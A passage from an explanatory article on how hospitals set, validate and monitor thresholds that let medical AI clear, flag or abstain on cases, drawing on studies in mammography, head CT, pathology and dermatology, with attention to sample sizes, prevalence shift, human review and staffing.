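|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | Diseased | 29 | 46 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | Diseased | 59 | 93 |
| Sensitivity of at least 99% | Diseased | 299 | 473 |
| Negative predictive value of at least 99.5% | Cleared | 598 | 947 |

In the invented batch used earlier to explain the counting rules, 2 of the 600 cleared cases had disease, or 0.33%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 1% for this rate, so the batch would not support a negative predictive value of 99.5%.

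Diseased cases are much harder to collect than cleared ones. In the mammography data behind *A novel statistical framework*, 864 of 114,229 examinations (0.76%) showed cancer, so a similar programme would need about 7,800 consecutive examinations to find 59 cancers. It could collect 598 cleared cases in days, but the claim they support would be nearly worthless, because software that cleared every woman without looking at the images would already have a negative predictive value of 99.24%. Screening needs a much stricter limit on cleared cases, such as 99.9%, which requires 2,995 cleared cases with no error.

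### Why one set of cases cannot both choose and test a threshold

The 5% chance of passing a threshold that falls short applies to one threshold chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 rules for clearing cases, and each has a true negative predictive value just under 99.5%. On 598 cleared cases, each rule has about a 5% chance of showing no errors. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one rule passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rules tested on the same patients give related results, so the real chance is lower than 64%, but it is still above 5%. If the developer then reports the rule that passed with 95% confidence, the test does not support that claim.

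The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the 20 rules, leaving each with 0.25%. Each rule must then clear 1,196 cases without an error, instead of 598.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids that penalty. The developer lists the thresholds in advance from most to least cautious, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however long the list is. The list should start at a threshold that clears enough cases to have a chance of passing. A very cautious threshold may clear only 200 cases, which is too few to support 99.5% even with no errors, and testing would end there.

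Sensitivity is an exception when all the thresholds use the same score. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so a developer who raises it until it reaches the lowest-scoring cancer is already testing thresholds in a fixed order. With 59 cancers, setting the threshold at the lowest of their scores gives 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%.

*OraRefer* contrasts this with the usual conformal threshold, which guarantees the sensitivity only on average. With 59 cancers and a target of 95%, the conformal threshold is the third-lowest score. It sends fewer patients to a human, but a binomial calculation gives a 43% chance that the true sensitivity at that hospital is below 95%. A vendor could describe either threshold as guaranteeing 95% sensitivity, so a buyer should ask which guarantee the vendor means.

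Another solution is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a triage system whose thresholds were chosen on data reserved for that purpose. The lower threshold is the highest one with a negative predictive value of at least 98% on those data, and the upper threshold is the lowest one with a positive predictive value of at least 95%. Both targets apply to observed values, with no safety margin. If 2 of 100 cleared nodules were malignant, the observed negative predictive value would be 98%, but the true value could be as low as about 94%. The separate test shows whether the thresholds also meet their targets on other cases. If they fail and the developer adjusts them and retests on the same cases, those cases are no longer a separate test set.

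Some newer methods make the bound hold for a whole family of rules. *ShiftGuard* (2026) fixes the full list of combinations of method, threshold and number of calibration images before anyone looks at the labels. With at least 95% probability, no rule in the family has a true error rate above its calculated bound, so the developer can choose any of them. The guarantee covers the average over a population like the calibration cases, not individual images or arbitrary changes in the images. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) covers systems with two thresholds, which abstain on the middle scores and must limit both kinds of error among the cases they answer. It also needs a separate calibration sample, but it assumes nothing about how good the score is.

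### Conformal triage at a hospital

Conformal triage combines these pieces for a hospital that has bought an AI model and cannot retrain it. The algorithm needs only the model's score for each scan and a set of the hospital's own labelled scans.

1. The hospital chooses a minimum negative predictive value for cleared cases, a minimum positive predictive value for flagged cases, and an accepted chance δ that the guarantee fails.
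2. It collects recent scans that represent its future patients and finds out which of them are abnormal.
3. The software lays out a grid of possible thresholds between 0 and 1.
4. For each possible clearing threshold, it counts the abnormal scans among those the threshold would clear and calculates the upper binomial limit on that error rate.
5. It moves from the strictest threshold towards looser ones and keeps the loosest one it reaches before the limit exceeds the allowed error rate.
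6. It chooses the flagging threshold in the same way, using the normal scans among those flagged. If the hospital wants both guarantees to hold together, each step uses δ/2.
7. The AI abstains on any new scan with a score between the two thresholds.

This method limits the error rate among the cases the AI answers, separately for cleared and flagged cases. That is closer to what a hospital needs to know than what the conformal method described earlier for prostate biopsies provides, which is a set of possible answers.

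Researchers tested it at Massachusetts General Hospital with a head CT model that the hospital had developed to find bleeding in the skull. The hospital then noticed that the model also detected other major abnormalities, such as tumours. The researchers had two collections of consecutive examinations. A neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience examined all 827 scans in the smaller one. For the larger one, software extracted the labels of 9,122 scans from the written radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. The researchers used 3,000 scans from the larger collection for calibration and tested the result on its remaining scans and on the smaller collection.

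A single threshold with a negative predictive value of 95% had a positive predictive value of only 55%, with 233 false alarms. Conformal triage with targets of 95% and 90% cut false alarms to 8, or 5% of flagged cases, and abstained on 14% of scans. One version met a 95% target for both values while abstaining on only 4.9% of scans, but the researchers considered results at that extreme unstable because they were based on few cases.

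The algorithm was also compared with a rule designed by hand by an expert. The rule flagged a scan if the model gave at least three slices a probability of 0.9 or more, and cleared it if no more than one slice was above 0.6. Its positive predictive value was 92% on the smaller collection and 70% on the larger one, although both came from the same hospital. This is a good reason to calibrate on local cases instead of carrying over a rule that worked elsewhere.

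On the smaller collection, however, conformal triage missed its target for negative predictive value. The researchers attribute this to the calibration labels, which were based on reports. They consider the expert's labels on the smaller collection more reliable and less likely to miss an abnormal scan. If some calibration scans labelled normal were actually abnormal, the algorithm would have set the clearing threshold too high. The binomial limit accounts for chance but not for wrong labels. A hospital that calibrates on its own routine reports will get a threshold that allows the kinds of misses its radiologists already make.

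A negative predictive value of 95% means that up to 1 in 20 cleared patients has a major abnormality. That error rate may be acceptable for ordering a worklist that a radiologist will read in full, but not for clearing scans that no human will read.

### When the disease becomes more or less common

All these guarantees assume that future patients resemble the calibration cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined what can go wrong when they don't. They tested rules based on conformal prediction sets, not the head CT algorithm, using models that predicted whether patients with lung cancer would die within two years. They applied models trained on one public collection to another in which deaths were less common (28 of 123 patients, or 22.8%).

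The 123 patients were split at random 200 times. Each time, 31 patients were used to correct the scores for the new death rate, 31 to set the conformal threshold and 61 to test the rule. The correction shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average predicted risk matches the observed death rate. The rule cleared a patient if "survives" was the only answer left in the prediction set, and sent everyone else to a human, including flagged patients. The accepted error rate was 10%. The results are averages over the 200 splits for the model that used clinical data.

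| Rule | Patients sent to a human | Share of patients who died whom the rule had cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all, scores not corrected | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold for all, scores corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

After the correction, the human workload fell by more than half, but the rule cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. Among the cleared patients, 14.8% died, not far below the 22.8% in the whole group. Yet the usual measure of a conformal method, the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true outcome, barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%.

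The conformal guarantee held throughout because it limits the error rate across all patients, most of whom survived. If the accepted error rate is α and the share of patients with the disease is π, all the errors can fall on patients with the disease, and the method can be wrong for up to α/π of them. Here that is 0.10/0.228, or 44%. In breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, a system with an overall error limit of 1% could miss every cancer and still stay within that limit.

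Setting a separate threshold for the patients who died closes this gap, but with an accepted error rate of 10%, the method needs at least nine deaths to set one, and a group of 31 patients had seven on average. With fewer than nine, the method can't exclude "dies" for anyone, so every patient goes to a human. Li and colleagues calculate that a hospital with this death rate would need 55 calibration patients to have at least a 90% chance of getting nine deaths. Even with 61 calibration patients, the rule still sent 85% of the other patients to a human.

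With a second model, based on measurements from the scans, the single threshold cleared about 41% of the patients who died whether or not the correction was applied, so the correction was not always the cause of these errors. The paper presents the study as an audit of a mechanism, not as clinical validation, because it used one small past collection. The size of the effect may not carry over to other data, but the α/π calculation applies to any method that limits only the overall error rate.

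A change in prevalence can also break a guarantee about the disease rate among cleared cases, even if the software and images stay the same. Suppose a threshold clears 2% of diseased cases and 60% of healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the AI clears 2 diseased and 540 healthy patients, so the disease rate among cleared cases is 2/542, or 0.37%. If 300 of 1,000 have it, perhaps because the hospital has started taking referrals from a specialist clinic, the AI clears 6 diseased and 420 healthy patients, and the rate rises to 6/426, or 1.41%. A report on missed disease as a share of all disease would not reveal this increase, because the system still catches or declines 98% of diseased cases.

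Clearing a case divides its odds of disease by 60/2, or 30, whatever they were before. If the hospital allows at most 0.5% disease among cleared cases, this threshold is acceptable up to a prevalence of about 13%, a limit the policy can state in advance. A change in prevalence also affects a threshold set from costs. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, a case that had a 0.2% chance of disease now has about a 0.8% chance, nearly four times the level at which clearing was worthwhile.

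This calculation assumes that the diseased patients are similar to those seen before. Patients from a specialist clinic may have larger tumours, which are easier to see, or rarer ones, which are harder to see. Either difference would also change the 2%, and measuring the new figure requires new labelled cases.

### How three studies fixed their thresholds

#### Safety bars for lung pathology

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system called PulmoFoundation on 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou. They proposed using it to reduce second opinions. If the AI classified a biopsy or a frozen section (a slide made during surgery) as malignant with high confidence, the first pathologist could sign the case out alone. A similar rule would let pathologists skip some of the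 extra stains used to identify the type of tumour.

The researchers set minimum positive predictive values (PPVs) in advance, which they call safety bars, of 99% for biopsies and frozen sections and 95% for each stain. They then chose the lowest score threshold that met each bar. At these thresholds, 68.8% of biopsies could skip the second review with a PPV of 100%, and 83.0% of frozen sections could skip it with a PPV of 99.1%. Pathologists could skip 44.5% of stain orders with a PPV of 96.6%.

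Only the performance bars were set in advance, although the abstract describes the thresholds as pre-specified. The researchers chose the score thresholds using the same patients on whom they reported results, so every reported value was bound to meet its bar. There were also too few patients to support the bar for biopsies. The 68.8% is 172 biopsies with no errors, which would support a positive predictive value of only 98.3% even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand. A claim of 99% needs 299 flagged cases without an error, and the study had only 179 malignant biopsies. For frozen sections, the figures imply 2 errors in 225 flagged cases, which supports about 97%.

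Guo and colleagues rightly present the thresholds as candidates for future deployment and recalibration elsewhere. The next step would be to lock the thresholds and test them on new patients.

#### A separate set of cases for gastric biopsies

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) did use separate cases to set thresholds. Three NHS health boards in Wales first supplied 150 stomach biopsy cases, enriched to cover all the conditions of interest. The team used these to set an alert threshold for each condition, favouring sensitivity while keeping false alarms tolerable. They fixed the thresholds before the evaluation started and did not retrain the AI, a commercial product from Ibex.

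The evaluation covered 848 consecutive cases. The AI flagged all 40 cancers (including high-grade dysplasia and high-grade lymphoma) and raised 23 false alerts. Six of the 40 were waiting in the routine queue, where the median time to a report reached 26 working days at one site. A pathologist had already signed out one case as a benign ulcer, but a second look prompted by the AI confirmed cancer.

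This is a fairer test than PulmoFoundation's because the order of events meant nobody could adjust the thresholds to suit the 848 cases. It is still small, with 40 cancers when 59 are needed to support a sensitivity of 95%. The reported confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 91.2% to 100%. The threshold for each condition was also based on very few cases. The 150 cases had to cover eight conditions, which would average about 19 each even if none were normal.

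An enriched set of cases is a sensible choice for setting sensitivity, since it includes diseased cases that would otherwise take months to collect. It can't be used to estimate how many alerts will be false in practice, because disease is much more common in the set than in routine work. In the 848 consecutive cases, 63.5% of cancer alerts were correct, as were 41.4% of alerts for low-grade dysplasia and adenoma, which only 12 patients had.

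The reference diagnoses may make the AI look more accurate than it is. Experts took a second look only where the AI and the original report disagreed, and they knew what the AI had found, so a cancer that both had missed would not appear in the results. Several authors work for Ibex. All three health boards used the same scanner model, so the thresholds are untested on any other.

#### Counting missed cancers in breast screening

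*A novel statistical framework* chooses the threshold by its expected effect on patients. The paper applies Mirai, an open-source model that scores a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to the 114,229 examinations and compares two thresholds for clearing cases without a human read.

The first threshold maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Many studies use it because it doesn't require them to decide how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. At this threshold, a score of 0.20, the AI would clear 75% of examinations, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had caught 141 of those cancers in ordinary practice.

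Youden's J does weigh missed cancers against unnecessary reads, however, because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In these data, a point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and a point of specificity is about 1,134 healthy women, so the method treats one missed cancer as equal to 131 unnecessary reads. In Chow's terms, it clears every woman whose risk is below average. The number of reads treated as equal to one miss rises as the disease gets rarer, but only because of the arithmetic, not because anyone judged that it should.

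The second threshold aims for no overall increase in missed cancers. Clearing cases loses some cancers that radiologists would have caught. But radiologists may also find more cancers among the remaining examinations, because they have fewer to read and know that the AI found them suspicious. If *E* is the number of cancers lost, *H* the number of cancers that the AI keeps for human reading but radiologists used to miss, and *r* the share of those that they would now find, the net loss is

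*E* − *r* × *H*

At a score of 0.05, *E* is 30 and *H* is 129. If *r* is 30%, radiologists detect about 39 additional cancers, miss 30 they would otherwise have found, and have 36% fewer examinations to read. The authors stress that the 30% is hypothetical, and their full table of results shows how much the outcome depends on it.

| Assumed share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Highest threshold with no net loss | Reduction in human reads |
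|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

If radiologists find none of them, every threshold in the table loses cancers. The paper suggests measuring the share they do find in a study where radiologists read with and without the AI's selection, and a programme shouldn't use this method until it has measured that share. Even when the net loss is zero, some women are worse off and others better off. At a score of 0.05, 30 women miss out on having their cancers caught by radiologists, while a different group of women benefits.

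A programme can also use the table to choose a threshold by deciding how many reads it must save to accept one more missed cancer. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 reads but misses another 111 cancers that radiologists would have caught, or one for every 397 reads saved. A programme that requires at least 500 saved reads per missed cancer would reject that move. Both thresholds were chosen and evaluated on the same examinations, so a programme would still have to confirm its choice on new ones.

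### What the written policy has to fix

A threshold is valid for a particular combination of software, equipment and patients, so the policy has to name all three. Someone should sign and date the policy before anyone sees the final test results.

| Item | What the policy should state |
|---|---|
| Versions | The version of the AI model and of any separate software that checks image quality or chooses which tiles to analyse |
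| Devices | The scanner or X-ray unit models, with their acquisition software and image-processing settings |
| Stain protocol | The reagents, staining machine and section thickness, for pathology |
| Patients | Who is eligible, and the range of prevalence in which the error limits hold |
| Thresholds | The exact values, and what happens to a score that falls exactly on one |
| Counting rule | How no-calls enter the reported sensitivity, specificity and predictive values |
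| Largest acceptable no-call rate | The rate and the period over which the hospital measures it |
| Stopping rule | The findings that end automatic clearing, and what happens to cases after that |
| Authority | Who may change each item, and what evidence they need |

The largest acceptable no-call rate should be based on the number of cases human readers can take on. Suppose a laboratory processes 1,000 cases a week, expects 250 no-calls and has enough pathologists to read 300. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about 14 in either direction, so a count above 300 almost certainly means something has changed. Without a limit, a system could keep its error rate low by abstaining on more and more cases, and the laboratory would notice only when the backlog grew.

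The stopping rule needs a number too, because people who depend on a system will find reasons to wait for more data. Suppose the hospital allows disease in up to 0.5% of cleared cases and has experts re-read 600 cleared cases each month. If the true rate is at the limit, they will find an average of 3 missed cases a month, and 7 or more in about 3% of months. The policy might require the AI to stop clearing cases at 7 and humans to read everything until the hospital finds the cause. A lower number would catch problems sooner but cause more needless stops, and the hospital has to make that trade-off before the first bad month.

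No one should be able to change a threshold alone, particularly someone who is also responsible for reducing the backlog. Each change creates a new policy, which needs its own version number and its own test on cases that were not used to choose the threshold. The manufacturer may have locked some settings, and some changes need a regulator's approval as well as the hospital's.

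## What happens to the cases the AI does not call

Abstaining protects a patient only if a person then makes the decision. The policy has to state who receives each case the AI does not call, how soon they must act and what AI output they see. It also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews.

### The ordinary pathway as the default

By default, a no-call should follow the pathway the patient would have had without the AI. In a breast screening programme with double reading, that means two human readers. In a pathology laboratory, the case joins the routine list in order of arrival. The hospital already has staff for this pathway and knows how it performs, whereas a special route for no-calls would need its own evidence. A blurred slide goes to a technician for rescanning first, but the case should keep its place in the queue.

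Crashes and network faults also leave cases without a result, and those cases need the same route as abstentions. The simplest arrangement is to put every case on the human reading list at the start and remove it only when the AI returns a completed "cleared" result. A human then reads any case whose result never arrives. If the list starts empty and the AI adds cases to it, one lost message can leave a case unread.

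A no-call may have no score, and a worklist that sorts by score can put blank entries last. In the invented batch of 1,000 cases, that would place the 250 no-calls, 18 of them diseased, behind 600 cleared cases, only 2 of them diseased. If new cases arrive as fast as the readers can work, they may never reach the end of the list. The policy should set a maximum wait, counted from the day of the scan, and name the person who must act when a case exceeds it.

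Some systems send declined cases to another model. In *ConfTriage*, a language model assessed lung nodules from written descriptions and resolved 76.5% of cases, and a specialist image network took the rest. The pipeline accepts the network's answer no matter how uncertain it is, although in earlier work the same network reached 95.63% accuracy by answering only the 55.08% of cases it was most certain about. The second model also needs to be able to abstain and pass cases to a human reader.

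### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed decision referral, in which the AI clears examinations that score below the lower of two thresholds and refers those between the two to a radiologist, who doesn't see its output. If an examination scores above the upper threshold and the radiologist calls it normal, the software shows a warning as a safety net.

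They simulated this on past examinations from the German screening programme. They chose the thresholds using data from one set of women, then tested them on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations the AI clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
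| Decision referral, main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, favouring sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| Decision referral, favouring specificity | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the same model improved on the radiologist's results when it left uncertain cases to the radiologist. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, including the wrong ones. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study could not measure how often the AI clears a cancer that both readers also miss. Vara, the Berlin company that develops the software, funded the study.

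### PRAIM, decision referral in routine use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of Vara's software at 12 German screening sites. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged examinations as "normal" when it scored them as clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software scored it as highly suspicious, a safety net alerted the radiologist. The software made no prediction for the other examinations, about 39% of those in the AI group. Two radiologists read every examination, including these.

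For each examination, the radiologists chose between the AI software and their usual viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

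The safety net probably explains much of the gain. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its 2,233 warnings, and those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Of the 1,679 cancers found in that group, 20 were in examinations tagged normal. Cancer was found in about 1 in 7,700 examinations with that tag, compared with 1 in 64 of the others (including those that triggered the safety net).

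The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists could see the normal tag in the worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software, then switched back to their usual viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, and the gap in cancer detection was smaller than after adjustment, at 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000.

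The researchers changed their analysis plan to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. They checked the method with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain. A trial that assigned examinations at random would avoid this bias.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. Radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 with the AI and 0.8 without it. Researchers will need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether finding these cases prevents later invasive cancers. Vara updated the AI models three times during the study while monitoring their predictions live, so the figures cover several versions.

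Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Human readings would have fallen by 56.7%, cancer detection would have stayed 16.7% above the control group's, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. The calculation leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as well without the easy ones in between.

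### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Decision referral relies on the AI's confidence alone, but a radiologist may do no better on the cases where the AI is uncertain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that also estimates how well clinicians perform at each AI score. CoDoC works with a finished AI product because it needs only the scores from it.

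CoDoC looks for the deferral rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on sensitivity. Suppose the AI flags cases that score around 0.6. Deferring them changes the result only if the clinician would call the case normal. If those cases make up 2% of all healthy patients and 0.5% of all diseased ones, deferral raises specificity by 2 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the gain is larger than the loss, so CoDoC defers. With λ at 0.9, the weighted loss is 0.45 and the gain only 0.2, so the AI's flag stands.

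CoDoC, which defers some cases to the usual double reading, was tested on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Its specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for double reading alone, and its sensitivity was no worse. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested their deferral system on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, using five commercial AI products for tuberculosis. It improved three of them but not the two strongest. To see whether any rule based on confidence could have helped those two, the researchers let the system train on the test cases and use up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even then, deferral brought almost no improvement, because the two products were markedly more accurate than the radiologists who would have received the uncertain cases.

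Tuning the method requires an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed result, such as a biopsy, for every case. The tuning data for the British mammograms included 60,755 cases, of which 1,198 were cancers. Such data become harder to collect once the AI is in use, because clinicians don't give an opinion on the cases it clears. A hospital that wants to retune the system later has to keep sending some of those cases to clinicians.

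Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, measure the errors of the whole arrangement. At coverage τ, the joint risk is

JRC(τ) = Rₘ(τ) + Rₕ(τ)

where Rₘ is the number of AI errors and Rₕ the number of human errors, each divided by all cases. In the invented batch, the AI made 72 errors. If readers got 15 of the 250 no-calls wrong, the joint risk would be 87/1,000, or 8.7%.

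They applied this to ultrasound images from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours, which 66 doctors had assessed. Results were best when the AI and doctors shared the cases, and beyond a certain point, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse. With images from unfamiliar hospitals or ultrasound machines, the best balance sent more cases to doctors, so a threshold chosen on familiar images may refer too few. Doctors also made more errors on the cases where the AI was uncertain, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its readers will be as accurate on no-calls as they are on average.

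### What to tell the reader

Readers who see an AI's answer tend to rely on it even when it is unreliable, which is called automation bias. Leibig and colleagues therefore hide the AI's output on referred cases.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, give similar advice for AI that diagnoses from medical records. They recommend showing the reviewer the evidence and a low-reliability alert, but not the AI's diagnosis. In their main test, the half of cases sent to review contained 96.6% of the AI's errors, so about 31% of its diagnoses in that half were wrong. They did not measure how clinicians respond to this display.

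Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference. Radiologists saw whether the AI's result was reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. For uncertain cases, the software suggested that they rely on their own judgement. Their sensitivity was 95% (the article's summary gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly.

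This large gain in sensitivity may not carry over to screening. Negative predictive value without AI was only 66.4%, so if the readers did better than guessing, at least a third of the cases must have had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. Hall gives no separate results for the uncertain cases, so the gain may have come from the confident ones. A small study can also miss a real fall in specificity. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the approach needs larger reader studies.

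Readers can also infer part of what the software hides. In PRAIM, radiologists could tell from a missing tag that the AI had not called an examination normal. They spent a median of 30 seconds on examinations without a prediction and 16 seconds on tagged ones, although those without a prediction were probably harder to read anyway. Until there is better evidence, the cautious course is to tell readers when there is no AI result and why, and to withhold any score until they have recorded an opinion.

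### What a rise in no-calls does to staffing

If a service receives 400 cases a day and its AI's no-call rate rises from 10% to 25%, the number of no-calls rises from 40 to 100 a day. If the AI still flags 60 cases a day, the 60 extra no-calls are cases it would previously have cleared. The effect on the workload depends on how the service uses the AI.

| Use of the AI | Human readings a day at 10% | Human readings a day at 25% | Increase |
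|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders a worklist | 400 | 400 | None |
| Replaces one of two readers, except for no-calls | 440 | 500 | 14% |
| Clears cases alone, one human reads the rest | 100 | 160 | 60% |
| Clears cases alone, two humans read the rest | 200 | 320 | 60% |

In PRAIM, radiologists took an average of 67 seconds to read an examination without a normal tag. At that speed, 60 extra readings take just over an hour. Dermatology needs far more time. *Autonomous AI*, a web page from Skin Analytics, which sells skin cancer software, assumes 10 minutes of a clinician's time for a remote review and 20 minutes for a face-to-face appointment. Sixty extra patients a day would then take 10 hours if reviewed remotely or 20 hours if seen face to face.

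Suppose the service with one human reader has staff for 120 readings a day. It used to have 20 to spare, but now it falls 40 behind each day, so after 20 working days 800 cases are waiting. If the readers take flagged cases first, all the waiting cases are no-calls. That leaves 60 readings a day for no-calls, so a new one waits about 13 working days.

### When capacity and safety conflict

A manager could eliminate that backlog by raising the threshold until the AI clears 60 more cases a day. If 1% of those cases have the disease, the AI will wrongly clear three patients with the disease every five-day week. Waiting harms patients too, but in cancer screening a reading that comes two weeks late will usually do less harm than a false all-clear that lasts until the next round. Hours matter with a bleed in the brain, which is a good reason to limit the AI to reordering a list that humans read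 in full.

The hospital should leave the safety threshold unchanged while it finds more readers or takes in fewer cases. It can also sort the no-calls by score so that the most likely cancers come first, as long as the maximum wait still applies to the others.

Konuk and colleagues suggest that administrators use joint risk curves to match the number of referrals to the doctors available. This is sensible before launch, when the hospital can test the resulting threshold, but dangerous as a daily quota. A system that always refers the 40 least certain of 400 cases will still refer only 40 on the day a scanner fault makes all 400 results unreliable, and the no-call rate will stay at 10%.

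### Skin cancer referrals with no clinician review

HealthDay (2026) describes an AI pathway for urgent skin cancer referrals that covered 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. The software first checks that the picture is a dermoscopic image (a magnified close-up of the skin) of good enough quality. It then classifies the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. It discharges patients with a benign result without a clinician's review and sends high-risk cases to a dermatologist, who examines the images remotely.

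The AI selected 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged this way. Remote dermatologists discharged another 24% and 25%, so many of the patients the AI did not discharge also avoided an appointment. The researchers estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 clinician hours compared with face-to-face care, a 62% gain in capacity.

False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up, but HealthDay doesn't report how many cancers were missed or how long the follow-up lasted. A grant from the skincare brand La Roche-Posay partly funded the study. Lucy Thomas, who led the study, sits on Skin Analytics' clinical advisory board.

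In an evaluation of Skin Analytics' software, DERM, dermatologists reviewed the cases that DERM would have discharged and overturned 754 of those decisions (36%), according to NIHR ARC KSS, a research body in south-east England. Seven of the 754 cases turned out to be cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. That is one cancer for every 108 overturned discharges and about one for every 300 discharges DERM proposed.

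Saving clinicians' time doesn't necessarily shorten waits. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* cites early evidence that DERM could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway. But *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026), covering 24 NHS trusts, found no consistent reduction in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis, with some trusts improving and others getting worse. Even so, Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) announced a region-wide deployment in October.

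### Falling back to full human review

When an AI fails its safety test, every case should go through the ordinary pathway. Qiu and colleagues built this fallback into their system, in which a small language model takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis.

1. On 120 to 300 local cases with known answers, the system finds the score that would accept the most reliable half, and freezes it as the threshold.
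2. It calculates a lower 95% confidence limit for the share of correct diagnoses among the accepted cases. If the limit is at least 95%, the AI may accept cases above the threshold.
3. If not, the AI runs every consultation five times, and the system tests the consensus in the same way.
4. If that fails too, clinicians review every case.

Once the threshold is fixed, the share of cases the AI accepts can rise above or fall below half on any given day. The researchers simulated the procedure on 200 random splits of each of four collections of cases.

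| Cases | Passed with one run | Passed with five runs | Clinicians review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 17.5% | 82% | 0.5% |
| Mixed specialties, target lowered to 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer | 28% | 0% | 72% |

The fallback was clearly right for the mixed specialties, where the model diagnosed only 48% of cases correctly. In the liver cancer group, the system usually fell back even though 98.9% of the diagnoses in the most reliable half were correct. This was probably because that half included only 60 of the 120 calibration cases. With no errors in 60 cases, the lower limit on accuracy is 95.7%, but one error lowers it to 92.9%. More calibration cases would prevent many of these unnecessary fallbacks.

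A more lenient limit is not a safe alternative. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records and lowered the confidence level to about 84%, the AI passed in 22.5% of splits, but it missed the 95% target on the test cases in all of those splits.

The simulation used only past records, and the test takes place before launch, so the test protects later patients only if the hospital repeats it when something changes. The hospital also needs enough readers to take over. In the service with 400 cases a day and one human reader, full review would raise daily readings from 100 to 400. If the hospital has cut its staff to suit the AI's normal coverage, it needs a standing agreement with outside readers, or the fallback will create a backlog.

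## How stains, scanners and software change the scores

When a laboratory switches to a new batch of stain, or a screening unit upgrades its X-ray software, the AI computes its scores from slightly different images. If the scores fall while the AI and its thresholds stay the same, the system abstains on some cases it would have flagged and clears some it would have abstained on.

### What a small shift in scores does

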